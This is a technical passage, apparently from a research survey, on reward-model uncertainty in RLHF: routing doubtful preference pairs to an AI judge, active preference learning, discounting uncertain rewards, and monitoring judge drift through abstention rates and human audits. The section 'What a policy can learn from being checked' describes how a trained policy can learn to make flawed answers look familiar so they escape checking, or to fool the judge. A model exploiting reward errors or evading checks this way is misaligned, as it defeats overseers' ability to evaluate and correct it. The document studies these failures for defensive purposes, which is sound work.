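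Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt. The preference model puts A above B by 0.9 and above C by 1.2, and B above C by 0.3. It puts D, which is long and elaborately formatted, above A by 0.3, above B by 1.2 and above C by 1.5. Only the A–D pair exceeds the threshold. The table shows the advantages without routing and after each possible verdict on that pair.

| Answer | No routing | Judge prefers A | Judge declares a tie | Judge prefers D |
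|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.37 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| B | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| C | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 1.57 |

Without routing, training reinforces D most. If the judge prefers A, that one verdict is enough to make training reinforce A most. D's advantage stays slightly positive because the preference model still ranks it above B and C. A wrong verdict for D would do more harm than no routing, because it would nearly cancel A's advantage and raise D's by more than half.

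### Why the uncertainty has to concern pairs

Many reward models score each answer on its own. Xu and colleagues argue that uncertainty is ill-defined for such a model when it learns from preference pairs. Suppose one model scores two answers 3 and 1, and another scores them 103 and 101. Both predict the same difference of 2, so they fit any set of preferences equally well. But their scores for each answer differ by 100, so an operator who measured uncertainty by that spread would conclude that the models disagree completely.

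Adding the same constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt leaves its predicted preferences unchanged, so preference data can't determine that constant. The spread in different models' scores for a single answer therefore combines real uncertainty about the answer with arbitrary differences in the constant. Using the difference between two answers' scores avoids this problem because the constant cancels. Human ratings of single answers would also solve it, but they are scarcer than preference data.

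This argument doesn't rule out reward models that score answers one at a time. An operator can train several, compute the difference between each model's scores for two answers, and measure how much those differences vary across the models. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, describes another remedy, penalising each model during training unless its two scores for a pair add up to about zero. It notes that people often overlook this step.

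Even with centred scores, adding the uncertainties of two scores can overstate the uncertainty in their difference. If each score could be off by 1, the bounds in *RewardUQ* allow the difference to be off by 2. This happens if one score is 1 too high and the other is 1 too low, but if both are off by the same amount in the same direction, the errors cancel.

### Better verdicts, smaller gains in the trained model

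Xu and colleagues compared their router with one that sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how often the combined system picked the answer that the benchmark marks as better.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
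| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

When 42.5% of RewardBench pairs were routed to the judge, choosing them by uncertainty achieved 86% of the improvement available from judging every pair, while choosing at random achieved 36%. However, the judge took longer on uncertain pairs. Routing 24.1% of pairs by uncertainty took 540 seconds, about as long as routing 42.5% at random. In that time, uncertainty routing reached 90.6% accuracy and random routing reached 89.1%, an advantage of 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 points when both routed 42.5% of pairs.

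The router misses the preference model's errors on pairs that the model rates as familiar. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the writing style favours the worse answer, routing by uncertainty raised accuracy from 44.9% to 65.3%. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 78.9%, so the remaining gap comes from pairs that the router did not send to it.

Xu and colleagues then used the router to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,456 prompts, with four answers to each. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often the trained model beats an older version of GPT-4, and the AlpacaEval figure corrects for answer length. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

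| Feedback during training | Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | – | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Preference model only | None | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Random pairs to the judge | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| Uncertain pairs to the judge | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| Random pairs to the judge | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |
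| Uncertain pairs to the judge | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning with the preference model alone. The router's best result on Arena-Hard was 1.7 points higher than the result without routing, but the intervals overlap (27.6% to 31.7% with routing, 26.2% to 29.7% without). Across three thresholds and three benchmarks, routing by uncertainty beat routing at random in eight of nine comparisons. This is encouraging, but the nine comparisons come from only three pairs of trained models.

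The gains were smaller partly because the router sent fewer pairs for a second opinion. A threshold of 1.30 routed 42.5% of RewardBench pairs but only 9.0% of the pairs in training, so most of the policy's answers were apparently similar to the preference model's training data. A longer run, in which the policy drifts further, would better test whether the router prevents the problem it was built for.

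In this system, every second opinion during training comes from another language model. Xu and colleagues leave it to future work to send uncertain pairs to human annotators. Each verdict affects only the advantages in its own group. The system doesn't add the verdict to the preference model's training data, so that model will be just as uncertain about a similar pair in the next round.

### When people answer the queries

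In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games. During training, people compared pairs of video clips of the policies' behavior, each one or two seconds long. The system trained three reward predictors on different random samples of these comparisons. It then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and asked people about those on which the predictors disagreed most.

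With 700 labels, the policies did nearly as well on the robot tasks as policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Each human answer went into the reward model's training data and so affected its later predictions, unlike the verdicts in Xu and colleagues' router.

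In tests with simulated labels, choosing queries by disagreement did worse than random choice on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would help. Predictors can disagree strongly about behaviour that the policy will soon abandon anyway.

Active preference learning means choosing comparisons for the information they provide. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a nine-billion-parameter language model at Google DeepMind. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers. An ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted a preference for every pair of answers, and the system requested a preference for the pair on which those predictions varied most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, comparing "Positive." with "Positive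 sentiment." would be useless, so the system would choose "positive" and "Neutral" instead.

The method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but they get that figure by extending fitted curves far beyond the data. The measured tenfold reduction comes only partly from choosing informative pairs, because the method also updates the policy and the reward model after every batch, whereas ordinary training collects all its labels first.

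This system chooses which two answers to ask about but still asks about every prompt. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) also chooses whether to ask about each prompt. Each member of an ensemble of reward models votes for the best of 20 answers, and the entropy of the votes measures disagreement. With ten members, a 9–1 split has an entropy of 0.33 and a 4–3–3 split has 1.09. Prompts with high entropy get an outside label, which trains both the policy and the ensemble. For other prompts, the ensemble supplies the label, which trains only the policy, so the ensemble doesn't learn from its own guesses.

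On AlpacaEval, a small Qwen model trained this way with 31,500 outside labels had a length-corrected win rate of 15.3%, compared with 14.2% for the closest earlier method, which used 45,300 labels. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both methods reached 44.4%, but this one used 18,300 labels and the earlier one used 27,300. When Singhal and colleagues randomly chose the same share of prompts for outside labelling, the results were worse in all three repetitions, so the choice of prompts mattered, not just their number.

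AERO sets its threshold for each batch at the point that most clearly separates high entropies from low ones. This avoids tuning, but even a batch of easy prompts has a high-entropy group. The system sent 43% to 49% of prompts for outside labeling, and the rule has no condition for stopping once the ensemble is good enough.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report matching or beating fixed ways of choosing answers while using as little as a sixth of the annotated data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical guarantee on how many labels its selection rule needs.

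### Simulated people are easier to learn from

The large savings from active queries may depend on who answers them. During training, Asghari and colleagues simulated human choices with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had learned from real human feedback. Singhal and colleagues also used a reward model instead of people, and theirs always gives the same answer to the same question.

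Results with human labels were much less favourable. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used crowdsourced preferences for 12 simulated control tasks, and none of the methods it compared learned better from actively chosen queries than from random ones. This shows that a saving measured with a simulated annotator may disappear when people provide the labels. It doesn't rule out active queries working with people, because all the methods predicted the preferences poorly and the paper's own method was designed for a single annotator.

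Contradictory answers are a likely cause. The pairs that confuse a reward model often confuse people too, and an active method collects many of them. AERO tries to avoid this by filtering out pairs on which the ensemble's members are each close to undecided, with probabilities roughly between 29% and 71%. Removing the filter made little difference in the experiment, but the simulated annotator never contradicted itself, so the experiment couldn't show how much the filter would help with people.

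*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of the field, treats the choice of annotator as part of the same problem. A system could choose which comparison to ask about and also whom to ask, based on whose answer is likely to be most informative. Simulated experiments with a single annotator don't test the choice of whom to ask.

### Discounting uncertain rewards instead of asking

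Giving an uncertain reward less weight takes fewer resources than asking for a second opinion. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict a range for each answer's reward. They use the middle of the predicted distribution as the reward and the width of the range as a measure of uncertainty. They set the width with a conformal method, much like those that can set intervals for a judge's scores.

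They apply this to GRPO, a common training algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is called the answer's advantage. In their example, a prompt asks for a brief tip. A good short answer gets a reward of 8, a padded answer full of bold type and buzzwords gets 20, and the average reward across the four answers is 9. The good answer's advantage is −0.15 and the padded one's is +1.66, so training would encourage padding.

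To correct this, Pan and colleagues convert each range into a noise variance Nᵢ. They subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the rewards in the group, which leaves an estimate S of the real variation in quality. The new advantage is

discounted advantage = [S ÷ (S + Nᵢ)] × (reward − average reward) ÷ √S

The first factor falls from nearly 1 for a certain reward to nearly 0 for a very uncertain one. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the others. The padded answer's advantage then falls from 1.66 to 0.40, so training encourages padding much less. But training still discourages the good answer, whose advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.22 because the average still includes the padded answer's 20. If the padded answer's noise variance were above about 173, S would fall almost to zero and the whole group would barely change the policy.

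Asking for a second opinion can correct such a mistake. In the earlier group of four, ignoring the doubtful comparison between A and D has the same effect as a tie, with advantages of 0.70 for A and 0.90 for D. A correct verdict gives 1.37 for A and 0.23 for D. Discounting needs no second judge, causes no delay and can't introduce a wrong verdict. It suits cases where nobody available is much more reliable than the reward model.

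The paper's abstract reports that the method reduces exploitation of reward errors and improves the trained models, but the experiments test only reward prediction on existing datasets. On the half of the HelpSteer answers that the method was most certain about, it explained 54% of the variation in human ratings. The best alternative explained 53% on the half it selected, and a model without uncertainty estimates explained 36% on a random half. Pan and colleagues leave tests of the trained policies to future work. They also say that the method, though most needed when the policy's answers move far from the calibration data, may become unreliable there.

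Researchers have also lowered the reward for an answer when the reward models in an ensemble disagree about it. Work by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in *RewardUQ*, found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. If every model overrates the same kind of answer, the models agree and the reward isn't lowered.

### How good the uncertainty estimates are

Asking and discounting both depend on the reward model being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. *RewardUQ* tested four ways of estimating this uncertainty. The first uses an ensemble of small networks on top of a shared language model, and the second uses an ensemble of adapters that modify the language model's layers. The third switches off random parts of the model and measures how much its reward changes. The fourth uses a single linear layer and measures how well the training data cover an answer's features,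 which is similar to Xu and colleagues' measure of distance.

Each method gives an answer a range of plausible rewards, and a prediction counts as confident if the ranges of the two answers don't overlap. The comparison rewards confident right predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

score = confident right ÷ (right + 0.2 × wrong) − confident wrong ÷ (wrong + 0.2 × right)

Suppose a reward model is confident on 50 of the 80 pairs it gets right and on 5 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its score is 50 ÷ 84 − 5 ÷ 36, or 0.46. A model that was never confident would score 0.

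The linear layer scored best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. The linear layer and the small networks did much better on top of a model already trained to predict rewards than on the general language models used in most earlier studies. Larger models brought diminishing gains, apparently because they were more often confidently wrong.

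The uncertainty ranges also had calibration errors below 0.01, but this by itself is weak evidence that the ranges are useful. The measure penalises a range only when the true preference rate falls outside it, so a range from 0% to 100% would have no error. The score above is more informative because such a range would never count as confident.

All these tests used fixed pairs from RewardBench. *RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates on their own. A developer therefore needs fresh labels, collected late in training, to check the estimates, as with a judge's threshold.

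### When the second opinion arrives late

A language model can give a second opinion almost immediately. In Xu and colleagues' training runs, each batch produced 1,536 pairs, and between 92 and 276 of them went to DeepSeek-R1. The service accepted 200 requests a minute, so even the largest load took less than a minute and a half to submit.

If a person needed one minute per comparison, a batch of 276 would take more than four and a half hours, and all 21,363 comparisons in the run would take 356 hours. Ten annotators sharing the work would still delay each batch by almost half an hour. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls human feedback in every round impractical and proposes updating less often to reduce the workload.

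Training can also continue while people answer. Christiano and colleagues ran the policy, the labelling and the reward model as separate processes. Their contractors took three to five seconds per query but worked at uneven rates, so labels could bunch up in one stretch of training. One robot progressed irregularly because a contractor departed from the usual schedule.

A late verdict can still help with later responses if the system uses it to improve the reward model, as in Christiano and colleagues' design. In Xu and colleagues' design, a verdict changes only the advantages for one group of responses, so it is useless once the policy has changed. A system that asks people should therefore retrain its reward model on their verdicts, and perhaps discount the doubtful rewards until those verdicts arrive.

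Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the routing threshold so that requests stay within the judge's limit. This keeps training from stalling, but a sudden increase in unfamiliar answers would raise the threshold and leave more of them unchecked.

### What a policy can learn from being checked

Whether the system checks an answer depends on the answer itself, so training the policy can change how often checks happen. Suppose the reward model scores two kinds of flawed answer 1 point higher than a sound one. The first kind looks familiar, so it goes unchecked and keeps its 1-point advantage. The second looks unfamiliar, so the system sends it to the judge, whose verdict puts it 2 points below the sound answer. Training then makes the first kind more common and the second rarer. This happens even if the policy has no information about the router, because flawed answers that go unchecked receive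 higher rewards.

A policy can also benefit from having its answers checked. In Xu and colleagues' system, an answer that wins the judge's verdict receives +2, while a familiar answer might win by only 0.9. If the policy found a style that fooled the judge, it would gain by making its answers look unfamiliar. Discounting instead weakens the reward for anything unusual, including answers better than any in the training data.

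Developers can also build such an incentive deliberately. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes earlier work that encourages a policy to explore by rewarding behaviour on which reward models disagree. Its own method instead steers the policy away from answers on which an ensemble is easy to exploit. *RewardUQ* warns that highly accurate uncertainty estimates could give attackers a new target, but says current methods pose no significant risk.

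Random checks of familiar-looking pairs would reveal flaws that the router misses, but would do little to discourage those flaws. If the judge checked 2% of pairs containing the first kind of flaw, the average reward difference would fall only from 1 to 0.94. The judge would have to check a third of those pairs to bring it to zero. Retraining the reward model on the judge's verdicts could achieve more with far fewer checks, because it would also lower the reward for similar answers that nobody had checked.

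## What a rising abstention rate says about a judge

The answers that an AI judge evaluates change during training, and they also change when developers replace the evaluated models with newer ones. If the judge then abstains more often, this doesn't reliably show that it has become too weak for the new models. Abstention can rise while the judge is as good as ever, and a judge that has become too weak may abstain no more than before. An operator may still treat a rise as a warning because the system already records every abstention, so checking the rate requires no human labels.

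### Three ways the same judge can respond to newer models

Suppose a judge compares two models' answers to 1,000 prompts. It abstains on 200 pairs and judges the other 800, getting 40 wrong. Two newer models then replace the old ones, while the judge, the prompts and the abstention threshold stay the same.

A judge may abstain more often on new models because their answers to most prompts are similar in quality. For example, a judge that abstains on 10% of clear pairs and 60% of close ones will abstain on 200 of 1,000 pairs if 200 are close, and on 400 if 600 are close. Its abstentions double even though it is no worse at telling good answers from bad.

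Alternatively, the answers to 250 prompts may contain reasoning that the judge cannot follow. If its confidence falls below the threshold on all 250 pairs, and it still abstains on a fifth of the other 750, it again abstains on 400 pairs. But if its confidence on the difficult pairs stays as high as on the rest, it abstains on only 50 of them, and on 200 pairs in total. It guesses its verdicts on the other 200 difficult pairs and gets 100 wrong.

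| What changed | Abstentions | Accepted verdicts | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (old models) | 200 | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| Answers closer in quality | 400 | 600 | 30 (5%) |
| Answers too hard, confidence falls | 400 | 600 | 30 (5%) |
| Answers too hard, confidence stays high | 200 | 800 | 130 (16%) |

Weakness raises a judge's abstention rate only when the answers are too hard for it and its confidence falls. A sound judge's rate rises by the same amount when the answers it compares are closer in quality, and the rate of the judge that makes the most errors doesn't change. Even when weakness is the cause of a rise, the accepted verdicts are as accurate as before, so the operator loses coverage but not accuracy.

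The same ambiguity arises with judges that give scores. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) describes a team that compared eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on summaries of bug-report screenshots and legal contracts. The AI judge's scores became less useful for picking the best model, and the same happened on public benchmarks. Similar scores could mean that the models are equally good or that the judge misses the remaining differences, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

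### How abstention varies with the judge and the task

Whether a weak judge abstains more depends on how the operator sets the threshold. Badshah and colleagues ran four judges on MT-Bench, first with a fixed confidence threshold of 0.9, then with a threshold that SCOPE set on labelled cases to limit errors to 10%.

| Judge | Wrong without abstention | Abstained, fixed threshold | Abstained, SCOPE |
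|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 9.3% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8% | 4.7% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% | 6.7% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.5% | 19.1% | 45.7% |

With the fixed threshold, abstention was barely related to accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B abstained twice as often as Qwen2.5-7B, although it was slightly more accurate. With SCOPE, the least accurate judge abstained most, because its confident errors were visible in the labels and excluding them required a stricter threshold. The two columns also use different confidence measures, so the difference between them is not due to the threshold alone.

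Operators who monitor a judge for months usually keep the threshold fixed, so the fixed column is the better guide. Recalibrating on fresh labels every month would turn many hidden errors into abstentions, and the abstention rate would then be more informative about the judge. But those labels would already have shown the operator that agreement with people had fallen.

The choice of confidence measure can make a larger judge abstain more often than a smaller one. Badshah and colleagues measured confidence by votes among five prompts and applied Jung and colleagues' binomial test. On MT-Bench, coverage (the share of cases the judge decided) fell from 22.6% for the 7-billion-parameter judge to 17.1% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Five votes allow only three levels of confidence, so the test could accept few verdicts that weren't unanimous.

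Abstention also depends on the task, so the rate could rise if users start asking harder questions, with no change to the evaluated models. With SCOPE, Qwen2.5-14B abstained on 11% of RewardBench pairs and 89% of JudgeBench pairs.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

The best evidence that a weak judge can fail without warning comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 15 models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then marked each other's solutions as correct or incorrect. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the drop is not simply due to stronger solvers failing on harder problems.

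Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips, while strong models tend to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and reason consistently from it to a tidy wrong answer. Harder problems instead made the markers reject more correct solutions. The markers often solved the problem themselves for comparison, and on hard problems 39.1% of the wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the marker's own solution.

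On solutions by strong models, a stronger judge, GPT-4o, improved results only slightly more than the small Qwen2.5-7B did. The pattern also held for reasoning models, though all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Zhou and colleagues required a verdict on every solution, so their experiment does not show how many of the missed errors a confidence threshold would have caught.

Li and colleagues' tests of JEV come closer to measuring abstention. Without escalation, JEV was about ten points less accurate on JudgeBench pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on those written by GPT-4o, but its escalation rate was no higher. At a threshold of 0.9, it escalated 62.9% of the Claude pairs and 64.8% of the GPT-4o pairs. JEV's confidence still separated good verdicts from bad ones, since the cascade got only 11 of the 170 Claude pairs wrong, compared with about 50 for JEV alone. With samples this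 small, the true change in escalation from the GPT-4o pairs to the Claude pairs could be anything from an 11-point fall to a 7-point rise, and the two sets share only some of their questions.

Neither experiment follows a judge over time. No published study appears to have kept one judge and one threshold fixed across successive generations of evaluated models while recording both abstentions and errors. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) comes closest. It trains judges on answers from either a weak group of models, which solve 17% to 26% of the problems in one dataset, or a strong group, which solve 42% to 50%. The missing experiment would be simple because older models' answers to the same prompts are easy to regenerate. The main expense would be human labels for each generation.

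A judge can also be good enough even if it is weaker than the model it evaluates. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models worked on difficult open-ended mathematics problems and then checked their own solutions step by step. They consistently checked a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Dorner and colleagues' limit applies to how many labels such a judge can save when estimating an average, but it does not imply that the judge's individual verdicts are unreliable.

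### What to monitor alongside abstention

*PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with people because the cases have changed. The judge can also change, when a provider updates the model behind an API. An operator can tell these causes apart with four measurements.

A frozen reference set, which the current judge rescores at regular intervals, can show whether the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used 200 answers with human ratings and had the judge rescore one after every five new cases. Since the answers and ratings never change, a shift in the gap between judge and human scores means the judge or its prompt has changed. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, most scores rose by only 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected this change in all 60 simulated runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically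 after about 500 new cases. With 50 reference answers, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

The operator can use the frozen set to decide whether to look for the cause in the judge or in the cases. The set contains none of the new models' answers, so it cannot show whether the judge handles them well. Stable results also don't mean that the judge is right. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that high consistency on repeated cases often hides a severe bias toward one answer position.

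An abstention rate is more informative when the operator breaks it down by task. JEV escalates about 25% of questions on RewardBench and 65% on JudgeBench. Raising the share of JudgeBench-like questions from 17% to 50% would therefore raise total escalation from 31.5% to 45%, with no change in the rate for either kind of question. A breakdown also reveals local problems. In Li's simulations, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild loss of quality confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic could detect it with the same number of calls to the expensive judge.

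The operator can also run a stronger judge on a random sample of abstentions and accepted verdicts. If the stronger judge is confident about most of the abstained pairs, and people confirm its choices, the original judge was probably not capable enough to decide them. If the stronger judge is also unsure and people disagree with each other, the answers are probably close. More disagreement between the two judges on accepted verdicts suggests confident errors. This check works only within a certain range of difficulty. Li and colleagues sorted cases by how many of 13 other judges got them wrong. GPT-6 beat JEV by 13 to 15 points on cases that three to nine judges got wrong. On cases that ten or more got wrong, both scored 9.6%, although many of those labels were questionable.

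The fourth measurement is a regular human audit of accepted verdicts. The table shows what an operator would expect to see in each situation.

| Cause | Frozen set | Abstention on new cases | Stronger judge | Audit of accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers closer in quality | Unchanged | Rises | Also unsure about abstained pairs | Unchanged |
| Answers too hard, confidence falls | Unchanged | Rises on the hard tasks | Confident about many abstained pairs | Unchanged |
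| Answers too hard, confidence stays high | Unchanged | Flat | Disagrees with more accepted verdicts | More errors |
| Judge or its prompt changed | Changes | May rise or fall | Depends on the change | Depends on the change |

### An audit of 100 accepted verdicts

Suppose the accepted verdicts normally have an error rate of 5%. Each month, people recheck 100 of them without seeing the judge's choice, and ten or more errors trigger an alarm. The binomial distribution gives the chance of an alarm:

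| True error rate | Chance of ten or more errors in 100 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 15% | 94% |

The audit would therefore almost certainly expose the overconfident judge in the example, whose error rate rose to 16%, but it could easily miss a rise to 10%. It can also miss a serious problem in one task. If the error rate rises from 5% to 25% on a task that makes up a fifth of the verdicts, and stays at 5% on the rest, the overall rate is 9%, which the audit would flag only about 40% of the time. Separate audits are worthwhile for tasks where mistakes do the most harm.

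False alarms accumulate when the operator repeats the audit. At a false alarm rate of 3% a month, the chance of at least one in a year is 29%. Testing after every case is much worse. Li found that repeating an ordinary significance test after each rescored reference answer raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's remedy works like a series of bets, and a simple version suits audits. The operator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 3 (0.15 ÷ 0.05) for each wrong verdict and by 0.895 (0.85 ÷ 0.95) for each right one. While the true error rate is 5% or less, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the audits continue. If the error rate is 15% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after about 50 audited verdicts on average.

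Auditing accepted verdicts to see whether too many are wrong is a narrower check than formally testing the judge's calibration, and it takes far fewer labels. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* includes a test that can prove a correction to the judge's confidence has failed in a new domain. In simulations, the test detected none of the failures with up to 256 labels per domain, and only 13% with 1,024.

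When a judge marks single answers as right or wrong, its operator should track what share of the wrong answers found by reviewers the judge had rejected, as well as how many wrong answers it passed. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B's rejection rates applied to an old model that gets half its answers wrong and a new one that gets a tenth wrong. The judge would pass 32% of the old model's wrong answers, or 16% of all its answers. It would pass 83% of the new model's wrong answers, but these would make up only 8% of all its answers. An audit would find half as many wrongly passed answers, even though the share of wrong answers the judge caught had fallen from 68% to 17%.

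Reviewers should also note the kinds of mistakes they see. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed judge whose human reviewers, in weekly reviews, repeatedly found failures that hardly affected its agreement figures. Fixing these failures meant rewriting the guidelines that both the judge and the human raters followed.

### When reviewers cannot judge the answers either

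An audit measures disagreement between the judge and the reviewers. On a choice between two answers, if their mistakes are independent,

disagreement = judge's error × (1 − reviewers' error) + reviewers' error × (1 − judge's error)

If reviewers are always right, a rise in the judge's error rate from 5% to 15% raises their disagreement with the judge by ten points. If reviewers are wrong 20% of the time, disagreement rises only from 23% to 29%. An alarm with a 3% false-alarm rate would then need a threshold of 32 disagreements in 100, and would detect the change about 29% of the time, compared with 94% with perfect reviewers. If reviewers can only guess, disagreement is 50% regardless of the judge's error rate.

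When reviewers make the same mistakes as the judge, the audit counts those mistakes as agreement, as also happens with calibration labels. A good audit result may therefore show only that the judge satisfies these reviewers.

In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, at least three people rate the same cases, and the standard for the deployed judge is based on how much they disagree with one another. This prevents the operator from demanding more agreement from the judge than people reach among themselves, but it cannot reveal an error that all the raters make.

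For harder answers, the operator needs evidence that does not depend on a reviewer's overall impression. Tests can show whether code works, and specialists may be able to check a long argument step by step even if they could not have written it. The operator can also mix in problems that are too hard for ordinary reviewers but have known solutions. These methods measure the judge's accuracy only on tasks that somebody can check, and its accuracy may differ on the rest.

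Even when nobody can check the answers, disagreement between two strong judges sets a minimum for their combined error rate. Suppose each pair has one correct answer and the judges choose differently on 12% of pairs. One judge or the other must be wrong on each of those pairs, so their error rates add up to at least 12%, and at least one judge is wrong 6% of the time or more. Agreement between them doesn't set a maximum, because both may be wrong about the same pairs.
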